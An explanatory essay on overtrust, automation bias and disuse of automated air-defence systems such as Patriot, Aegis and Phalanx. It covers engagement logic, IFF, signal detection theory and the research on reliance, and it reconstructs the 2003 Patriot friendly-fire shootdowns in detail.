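# Overtrust and disuse of automated combat systems, from the Patriot shootdowns to machine learning

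## How automated combat systems work and what their crews do

Automated combat systems are radar-directed missiles and guns that can detect, identify and sometimes fire on targets by themselves. The crews who supervise them can fail in two opposite ways. Overtrust is following the system when it is wrong, and disuse is ignoring it or switching it off when it is right. The best-known cases of overtrust date from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

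ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American policy group, lists Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx among the long-serving weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. Patriot is a truck-borne missile battery that the US Army first fielded in 1984. Aegis, at sea since 1983, links the radars, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles.

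### One radar contact, step by step

The U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes what happens between detection and launch in unusual detail. It dates from when Patriot defended only against aircraft, and many specifics will have changed since, but the broad order still matches the outline in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

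A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted shelter, which is the only part with people in it during an air battle. Two crew members sit at consoles in the shelter. One initiates and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not engage friendly aircraft. A third crew member runs communications.

Suppose an object enters the battery's sector and the radar, sweeping its beam electronically, detects it. Software then opens a track, a file of the object's positions that it keeps updating, and sends it to the battalion's command post. A computer there checks whether it matches tracks from other batteries. Every combat system has to do something similar. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) describes the task as merging many sources of sensor data into one usable track picture.

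Track classification labels the object by type, such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). The label matters more than it did in 1987 because upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles, which leave the crew far less time than aircraft do. When the system labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile in 2003, the Patriot crew had under ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

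Identification is a separate step that determines whose object it is. In the automatic identification mode of the 1987 system, the computer kept a running score for each track. It compared the object's position, speed, radio replies and jamming emissions with criteria that the crew or the battalion had entered beforehand. A track gained points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and lost points for entering a prohibited volume of air. Every few seconds, the computer used the total to assign one of four labels: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. Peacetime, heightened alert and war each had their own set of point values, so the same flight path could earn a different label as tension rose. Operators could replace most labels by hand, but the U.S. Army preferred the automatic mode because it considered it faster, more reliable and more consistent than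 people when the criteria were well chosen.

This kind of scoring scheme is rule-based automation because engineers and staff officers wrote the criteria. In a learned classifier, machine learning fits the criteria to example data instead.

Whether the system automatically engages an object depends on both the object's label and the weapons control status that commanders set for each region of the sky. Under "weapons hold", the system engages nothing automatically. Under "weapons tight", it may engage objects labeled hostile, and under "weapons free", it may also engage those labeled unknown. It never automatically engages an object with any of the friendly labels.

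The computer then ranks the eligible tracks by threat. Each defended place has a priority from 1 to 8, and each track takes the priority of the most important place it threatens. The computer also works out how long the crew can wait:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the missile

If an aircraft is 70 seconds from a bridge and the missile needs 40 seconds to meet it there, the crew has 30 seconds to launch it. When less than ten seconds remain, the software moves the aircraft up the queue, ahead of others that threaten places of the same priority. It re-evaluates the whole queue once a second.

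Weapon assignment and launch come last. A launcher receives guidance data, counts down and fires, and the radar steers the missile towards the target. In the final moments the missile relays the target's echo from its own receiver, which makes the guidance more accurate. The crew can still abort the missile in flight. Switching off the radar's emissions also destroys any missile in the air, but the crew then loses every track on the screen.

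Aegis goes through much the same steps for more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Watermolen's *The shield of the fleet* (2025) describes how the radar detects targets, a computer merges the data into a single track file, operators select a weapon, and another computer calculates the timing and the intercept point. That sounds less automatic than ARI's description. The difference is presumably in the settings, because Aegis crews enter "doctrine statements" in advance, which are parameters that control how the program behaves in a given tactical situation.

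Phalanx leaves the least to its crew. According to *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021), a compilation of open sources, in automatic mode the search radar acquires an incoming missile at ten miles, the fire-control radar locks on at five, and the gun opens fire at about two. The gun fires until the threat is gone, then turns to the next one. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers those last two miles in ten to twelve seconds. The crew can override the gun or run it manually from the start.

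### Identification friend or foe

A radar echo shows that something is there. To learn whether it is a friend, air defenders rely heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe). An interrogator sends a coded radio query in the direction of the radar beam at 1.03 gigahertz, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers at 1.09 gigahertz. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes Mode 4, the encrypted version used at the time. Four timing pulses open the query, and up to 32 more prove that it comes from a friendly interrogator. The transponder replies with three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. It ignores any query that fails this check, because an enemy could otherwise make friendly aircraft give away their positions.

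A valid reply is therefore good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Airliners do not carry the military codes. Battle damage, a failed unit or a wrong encryption key can keep a friendly aircraft from replying, according to the military-history wiki at Fandom, and military users considered the equipment easy to jam. Some pilots also turn it off. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query from either side would trigger a reply and reveal them. The office concluded that in wars where the United States dominates the air, most unidentified aircraft will be American or allied, so a missing reply will probably not justify firing.

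Newer equipment does not remove the ambiguity. Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, identifies friendly platforms that carry a transponder, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Techniques that need no cooperation from the aircraft also have gaps. For example, a radar can detect the small frequency shift that a jet engine's spinning blades produce, but this identifies the engine and not the aeroplane, and the Boeing 757 airliner shares an engine type with the C-17 military transport.

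### Who fires: the control settings

Most combat systems offer some version of three settings. In manual control, a person picks the target and gives the command to fire. In semi-automatic control, the machine recommends and a person must consent. In automatic control, the machine fires unless a person vetoes it. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, Bertuccelli (2004) calls the semi-automatic setting "management by consent" and the automatic setting "management by exception". People also speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop".

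If the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, a Patriot in semi-automatic mode holds its fire, while one in automatic mode launches. Hesitation in automatic mode can therefore result in the system shooting down a friendly aircraft.

"Automatic" is also an imprecise description of a battery, because several controls interact, and someone who knows the position of only one can easily be wrong about what the battery will do next. The 1987 Patriot had one setting for automatic or manual identification and another for automatic or semi-automatic engagement, and the weapons control status determined which tracks the system could engage automatically. Launchers can be on standby or ready.

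A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little that is friendly flies. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and when it was first fielded the guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode at all. Crews did use it from the 1991 Gulf War onwards, once Patriot had to engage ballistic missiles, a task too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly.

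The usual argument for automatic fire is speed, which is hard to rebut for a gun like Phalanx. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that these weapons exist to respond faster than humans can react. Requiring a person's consent to fire does not guarantee against error either. In 1996, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* locked onto an American A-6E aircraft instead of the practice target the aircraft was towing. The gun was under manual control, and the ship's gunnery officer gave the order to fire too early.

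### From operating to supervising

As automation took over more of the sequence, the crew's work became supervisory control, which means monitoring an automated process and stepping in when needed. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes the skills this requires in air defence: understanding how the mission, the system's settings and one's own role fit together, configuring the system accordingly, reading its displays correctly, responding, and adapting when conditions change. Much of this work happens before any contact appears. The people who draw the safe-passage corridors and choose the point values decide in advance how the computer will treat many of the aircraft it detects.

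During a battle, the crew's remaining work is mostly watching. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the 2003 shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley found that successive upgrades had brought about this change over 25 years, while training and procedures stayed close to those for a manually operated weapon. He later argued, more harshly, that people are bad at sustained vigilance and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automatic one. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 and felt ignored, which may have influenced his view, but he based it on long observation of the crews.

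### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

*Trust* is a person's attitude that a machine will help reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, such as an operator's confidence that a track labeled "ballistic missile" really is one. *Reliance* is what the person does with the machine's output. An operator who doubts the label may still rely on it and fire because only eight seconds remain. *Calibration* is the match between trust or reliance and the machine's reliability in the current conditions. A well-calibrated crew accepts the labels in conditions where they have proved accurate and questions them when, for example, several radars close together are interfering with one another. *Overtrust* is trust greater than the machine's reliability warrants.

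*Misuse* means relying on automation when it would be better not to, as when a crew leaves its battery in automatic mode while friendly aircraft return through the sector. *Disuse* means ignoring, overriding or switching off automation when it would be better to use it, as when sailors tired of false alarms turn off the close-in gun and a real missile arrives. The Vietnam pilots who kept their transponders silent are harder to classify, because hiding from the enemy may have been worth the added risk of being shot at by their own side.

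*Automation bias* is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, an officer might approve a shot at a track labeled "hostile" without noticing that it is climbing steadily along an airline route. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no alert came. A watch officer might disregard a lookout's report of something low and fast because the threat queue is empty. *Complacency* is checking a machine less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. An operator who stops questioning identifications after a quiet month may be complacent for weeks before anything goes wrong.

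*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even when that advice is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a commander who sees drone-detection software mistake a bird for a drone might go back to human spotters, who make the same mistake more often. *Mode confusion* is acting on a false belief about which mode a machine is in, and so being surprised by what it does. In 2003 a Patriot battalion's tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Hawley explains that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order had the effect of telling them to fire.

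Automation bias is the easiest of these to allege after an accident and the hardest to establish, because justified reliance on a good machine looks the same from outside. Hawley defines the bias as "unwarranted" over-reliance, and whether reliance was warranted depends on what the crew knew about the machine's reliability in those conditions, and on whether they had time for a check that was likely to improve the decision. A Phalanx crew that lets the gun fire at a sea-skimming missile without making its own check in the last ten seconds has probably chosen well. A Patriot operator who has a minute, a radio and a track that behaves like an aircraft, but who fires on the label alone, has not chosen well, even if the label turns out to be right. The outcome reveals very little about whether reliance was warranted, because a sensible policy of following a reliable machine will occasionally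 end in disaster.

On doctrine, Hawley wants soldiers, not the system, to be the ultimate decision makers. An essay in War on the Rocks counters that a human in the loop sometimes makes results worse, as in ship self-defence. Both can be right, because the opportunity for a useful human check differs greatly between a close-in gun at sea and a missile battery under friendly air traffic.

Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with a mean of 6.9. Automation bias averaged 3.0, second from the bottom, although the technical specialists among the warrant officers took it more seriously. The groups were too small to compare statistically. The ranking is also a poor guide to how often automation bias occurs,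 because people who accept a machine's output without thinking are unlikely to notice that they do.

Better evidence has to come from elsewhere, and no one method supplies all of it. Theory addresses when a crew should follow the machine, given how often it errs and how much harm each error does. Accident inquiries record what crews did when things went wrong, but investigators may not be able to tell why. Formal analysis can show whether an interface permits mode confusion, ideally before the confusion causes any deaths. In the laboratory, experimenters can change an aid's reliability and see whether people's reliance on it changes to match. Field studies measure how often pilots and crews switch protection off and examine why, while scenario experiments test whether soldiers, officers and cadets accept or resist a machine's advice in military decisions. Trials and wartime reports provide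 evidence on whether machine learning makes overtrust or disuse worse than written rules did, and evaluations of training and doctrine provide evidence on whether anything corrects these failures.

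## Theory: when a crew should follow the machine

When the label "missile" appears beside a track, the crew needs to know how likely the label is to be right and how much harm each error would do. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s, combines both in one formula. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies the theory to the choice between engaging a target and aborting.

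### The best criterion

Suppose a classifier scores each object on speed, height and angle of descent, and labels it "missile" if the score passes a cut-off. Labelling a real missile is a hit, and failing to label one is a miss. Labelling an aircraft a missile is a false alarm, and leaving it unlabelled is a correct rejection. Missiles score higher on average than aircraft, but the scores overlap because a jet diving towards the battery can look much like a missile. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The *response criterion* is the position of the cut-off. Lowering it produces more hits but also more false alarms. Reducing misses and false alarms together requires greater sensitivity, which usually means a better radar or better software.

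One can express the criterion as a likelihood ratio, β: how many times more probable a score at the cut-off is for a missile than for an aircraft. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains that the best setting depends on how common the signal is and on the values of the four outcomes. In textbook form:

β* = ((1 − P) / P) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

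P is the base rate, the share of all observations that are missiles. The cost of a false alarm is the difference in value between leaving an aircraft alone and firing on it, and the cost of a miss is the difference between stopping a missile and letting it through. If missiles are rare, the first factor is large and only very strong evidence justifies firing. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence needed is a tenth of what it would be if the two were equally bad.

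### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The first factor was very large in the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose a hypothetical classifier correctly identifies 99% of missiles and mislabels one friendly observation in 10,000 (these are not Patriot's measured rates).

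If each sortie counts as one observation, the classifier produces about 9 true "missile" labels and 4 false ones. But several of the roughly 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions. Even one million observations would produce about 100 false labels, with the same 9 true ones.

| Situation | Missiles | Friendly observations | True "missile" labels | False "missile" labels | Chance that a label is right |
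|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, one observation per sortie | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 2003, a million observations | 9 | 1,000,000 | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| Mass missile attack (invented figures) | 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The million-observation figure is rough. Several batteries may also observe each missile, and repeated looks at one aircraft will tend to produce the same error. Still, the same software can show an operator a "missile" label that is probably right or one that is wrong eleven times in twelve.

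A missile is 9,900 times as likely as an aircraft to receive the label (0.99 divided by 0.0001). If the two errors are equally bad, β* is about 4,600 with one observation per sortie, so the label alone justifies firing. With a million observations per sortie, β* is about 111,000, and the label is far too weak to justify firing. But if the crew considers letting a missile through more than about 11 times as bad as destroying a friendly aircraft, perhaps because the missile might carry a chemical warhead into a crowded port, firing becomes the better policy even with only an 8% chance that the target is a missile.

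In a mass missile attack, by contrast, a crew should usually follow the machine. When 100 missiles arrive and most friendly aircraft stay away, almost any label an operator stops to question will be correct, and the delay will leave less time for the next one. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the conditions in 2003.

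The chance that a label is right can be much lower than the classifier's 99%, though the two are easy to confuse. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) illustrates the difference with an airport scanner that correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, an alarm means a threat only 16% of the time. In the paper's experiment, people who knew how likely an aid's answer was to be right used the aid more appropriately than people who knew its hit rate. The officer cannot tell which 16 of every 100 alarms are real, so the paper's suggestion that the officer need only check 16 bags does not follow. If the alarm is the only evidence, the best policy is to respond to every alarm or to none, whichever does less harm.

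A crew usually has other evidence too. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) combines it with the machine's output by replacing P in the formula with the probability of a signal given an alarm, or given silence. With a million observations, a "missile" label cuts the odds against a missile from 111,000 to 1 to about 11 to 1. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, one more piece of evidence that is 12 times as likely with a missile as with an aircraft would then justify firing. That evidence has to be independent of the label, so a second look at the radar data the classifier has already used adds little.

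### Compliance, reliance and false alarms

The same substitution makes the operator's best criterion for reporting a threat stricter when the machine gives no alarm than it would be without the machine. A perfectly rational operator will therefore fail to report some faint threats that they would have reported working alone.

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance from reliance, an idea that first appeared in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). *Compliance* is acting on an alarm. *Reliance* has a narrower meaning than usual here, which is staying passive because no alarm has come. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence is safe. In the table's mass attack, labels are more dependable than in 2003, but silence is less so. About one unlabelled object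 in 1,000 is a missile, compared with one in 450,000 in 2003 with one observation per sortie, so an ideal crew would comply more and rely less than in 2003.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that too much compliance leads to errors of commission and too much reliance to errors of omission. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested experimentally whether people actually keep the two responses separate.

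False alarms are the usual explanation for disuse. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined abuse as designers and managers automating a task without regard for the effect on the operator, who is left with whatever the machine does not do. They traced much disuse to designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

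A low criterion seems prudent to the designer because a missed missile may sink a ship, while a false alarm takes only a moment's attention. But the crew then hears many false alarms for each real one and starts to respond late or not at all, which is known as the *cry-wolf effect*. The theory predicts that people will respond less as the share of true alarms falls, even if the alarm never misses a real threat.

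Some of that decline is sensible. It is disuse only when the benefit of responding would have outweighed the risk and effort, which depend on the response. Firing on every alarm that has an 8% chance of being true may be reckless, but a two-second look at the screen is almost always worthwhile. Switching the alarm off is harder to justify, because the crew loses the nine real warnings along with the hundred false ones.

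Because the crew reacts to the machine, the best setting for the machine alone may also be wrong for the two together. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods that found this for monitoring tasks. A stricter criterion for raising an alarm makes the machine miss more threats, but the crew may respond to more of the alarms that remain.

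### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

A machine that rarely errs creates the opposite difficulty. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, but its argument applies almost unchanged to a missile battery. Engineers install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

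Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the machine may have become a novice. Operators also have to take over when something is wrong and the work is harder than usual, and they lack knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual plant operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has had no such preparation.

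Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A Patriot crew with under ten seconds to judge a label is close to that case.

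Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, and one of its claims is too absolute. Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, but vigilance experiments generally show a gradual decline rather than a fixed limit. The central difficulty does not depend on that limit, because even a fully alert operator cannot verify a decision that is too fast or too complex to follow.

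In the 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both stem from attention. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the automated one. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person checks it even less. The person may also look at the right display without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey reported complacency in experts as well as novices, which suggests that experience alone does not prevent it.

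Checking a reliable machine less often is partly an efficient use of a crew's time. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always catches an error. If the machine errs once in 100 decisions, the crew spends about 17 minutes checking for each error it finds. If the machine errs once in 10,000, the crew spends about 28 hours. That may still be worthwhile when an error kills a pilot, but it leaves the crew less time for other work.

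The crew rarely knows the machine's error rate. A machine that errs once in 100 decisions still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right, so even a long flawless run doesn't rule out an error rate that high. The run may also come from exercises or a quiet month, when the mix of missiles and aircraft was different from what the crew now faces.

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use two terms to describe how well trust follows such differences. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. A crew with poor resolution would trust a "missile" label nearly as much when it is right 8% of the time as when it is right 99.9%. *Functional specificity* is how far a crew trusts each of the machine's functions separately. A crew that lacks it might trust Patriot's anti-radiation missile label because the system has performed well against ballistic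 missiles.

Lee and See also say that reliance depends on factors other than trust, such as workload, self-confidence and lack of time, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people do.

### Bias or sensible deference?

If checking less can be efficient, some of what researchers call automation bias may not be bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the bias as relying "overly" on automated outputs. That definition requires a standard for how much reliance is too much, and many researchers judge this by the outcome. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), one common definition of overreliance is adopting a wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it in much the same way.

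The objection to an outcome-based definition of overreliance is that it relies on hindsight. If the crew gets one observation per sortie and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to fire on every target labeled "missile", which destroys about four friendly aircraft. The definition counts all four as overreliance, although a crew with no other evidence could not have chosen better.

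Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a better standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure how often people follow the machine when it disagrees with their own judgement, and compare this with how often an ideally rational person would follow it given the same information. Overreliance means following the machine more often than the rational person would. Poor discrimination is a separate failure, in which people follow the machine about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

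In an invented example, an operator and a classifier disagree about 100 tracks, and the classifier is right about 70 of them. On 20 of the 100, neighbouring radars are visibly interfering with one another, and the operator is right about 18 of those. An ideal crew follows the operator on those 20 tracks and the classifier on the other 80, and gets 86 right, compared with 70 if it always followed the classifier.

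A crew that always follows the classifier gets 70 right, 16 fewer than the ideal crew, because it over-relies. A crew that follows the classifier 80 times but takes no account of the interference gets about 62 right. Its overall reliance is ideal, so all 24 of its lost decisions come from poor discrimination. Telling that crew to trust the machine less would make its results worse unless it also learned to recognise interference. Even the ideal crew accepts wrong advice 12 times, and an outcome-based definition would count each of these as overreliance.

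Guo and colleagues express each loss as a fraction of what good collaboration could add:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

R is the ideal score, B is the crew's actual score, and Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the machine as often as the crew does. Δ is R minus the score from always following the person or the machine, whichever is better overall, so here it is 86 − 70 = 16. The crew that always follows the classifier has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, while the other crew has a discrimination loss of 1.5 and no reliance loss. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had missed.

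The method requires the person's own judgement from before the advice appears. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that without it, nobody can infer reliance when the person and the machine agree. Researchers can easily record that judgement in a laboratory, but a Patriot operator may see the machine's label first and have eight seconds to respond.

Some errors that look like overreliance may not involve deference. In a study of breast-cancer screening, Alberdi and colleagues found that computer prompts made some readers perform worse on some cases, even though readers could report distrusting the tool. One explanation they give is that dealing with false prompts takes time and concentration, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly. They object to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator for what may be a fault in the tool.

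Judging complacency requires its own standard, which is how often the person should have checked the automation. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this standard for a flight simulation, where the best pattern of checking was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. In earlier data, people with consistently reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first but improved over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse.

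To tell bias from sensible deference, researchers therefore need to know how accurate the machine was in those conditions, what the person knew about its accuracy, what other evidence was available, how much harm each error would do, and how much time and effort each check would take. Varying these factors also helps, because sensible deference should decrease when the machine becomes less reliable or checking becomes easier, while a fixed habit should change much less.

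The objection does not account for every case. Alberdi and colleagues describe a flight-monitoring experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. It is hard to call this sensible unless they were saving effort by not looking at the instruments. Only a record of where they looked could show whether they were.

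## Accident inquiries: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley puts the rate of fratricide, or fire on one's own or allied forces, at 18% of engagements. That figure is correct, but it is high largely because Iraq launched so few missiles. If crews had made the same two mistakes while engaging 100 missiles, the rate would have been 2%. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties.

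Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The British government published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss, but the US Army classified its own boards' reports. The public knows about the American findings from short official summaries, reporters, and Hawley, who read the boards' documents.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), Tornado ZG710 was starting its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

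The best account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry. The Board worked alongside American investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired. The rules of engagement allowed this as self-defence. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and that their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

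Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Board says about a minute, while Hawley mentions less than ten seconds in a passage about command posts. The Board's figure is more credible, given the evidence it had. It also makes the decision to fire look worse, because a minute leaves some time to watch a track. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

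Patriot's software could mistake a jet for an anti-radiation missile because the Army had defined those missiles broadly. It recognised them by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending towards a runway met them. The Board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

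An IFF reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the classification. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft logged no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off and that the most likely cause was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for returning without a working transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

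That explanation is a careful inference. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* records that the inquiry took 12 months, partly because of the wait for a technical study of the Tornado's IFF.

The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. The missing codes may have made no difference, because a power failure that disabled the aircraft's whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too.

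The battery was also badly isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. It had no data link of its own and could not see the wider air picture. The Board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) doubts that the crew could have confirmed the track over the relay in time.

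This left the crew with one check, the IFF query, which was not independent of the label because the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile. The crew therefore learned almost nothing new from seeing no reply, although it probably felt like confirmation.

Apart from the radar, there was also reason to doubt the label because air forces normally launch anti-radiation missiles from aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked the newspaper why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. But the shootdown happened on the third day of the war, and an isolated crew may not yet have known that Iraq's air force was staying on the ground.

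### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. US Central Command, which was running the war, said in a statement carried by Fox News that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. A defence official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) said the radar stood some distance from the main battery.

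Much less is public about this incident. None of the accounts describes what the Patriot crew saw on their screens or how long either side had to decide. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but Central Command confirmed only that it had locked on. The Defense Science Board described the battery as "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system", so the failed check was the pilot's identification of the radar.

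Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* cites the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that by then many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi missile system. When a Patriot radar locked onto them, some pilots manoeuvred hard and frantically called controllers to have the lock broken. One F-16 pilot said the damaged radar meant there was one fewer to target them with. The Air Force maintained that the pilot who fired had not known the radar was American. Even so, a pilot who expects friendly radars to be dangerous has less reason to wait and find out whose radar it is.

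### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* when two Patriot missiles destroyed his F/A-18 near Karbala. His father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said White saw the launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they hit in less than ten seconds.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the investigation. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same object and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others more convincing, and everyone became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

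*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail about this second battery, Echo. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with its battalion but had left Echo before the shootdown, and he relied on unnamed Army sources. They told him that Echo's screens showed a highly credible ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's position. Friendly aircraft were also clearly visible in the area. Intelligence briefings before the war had predicted attacks there with chemical warheads.

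The crew had only seconds. One of the console's displays shows a track's speed, which should distinguish a missile from an aircraft, but the Patriots were launched before anyone had checked it.

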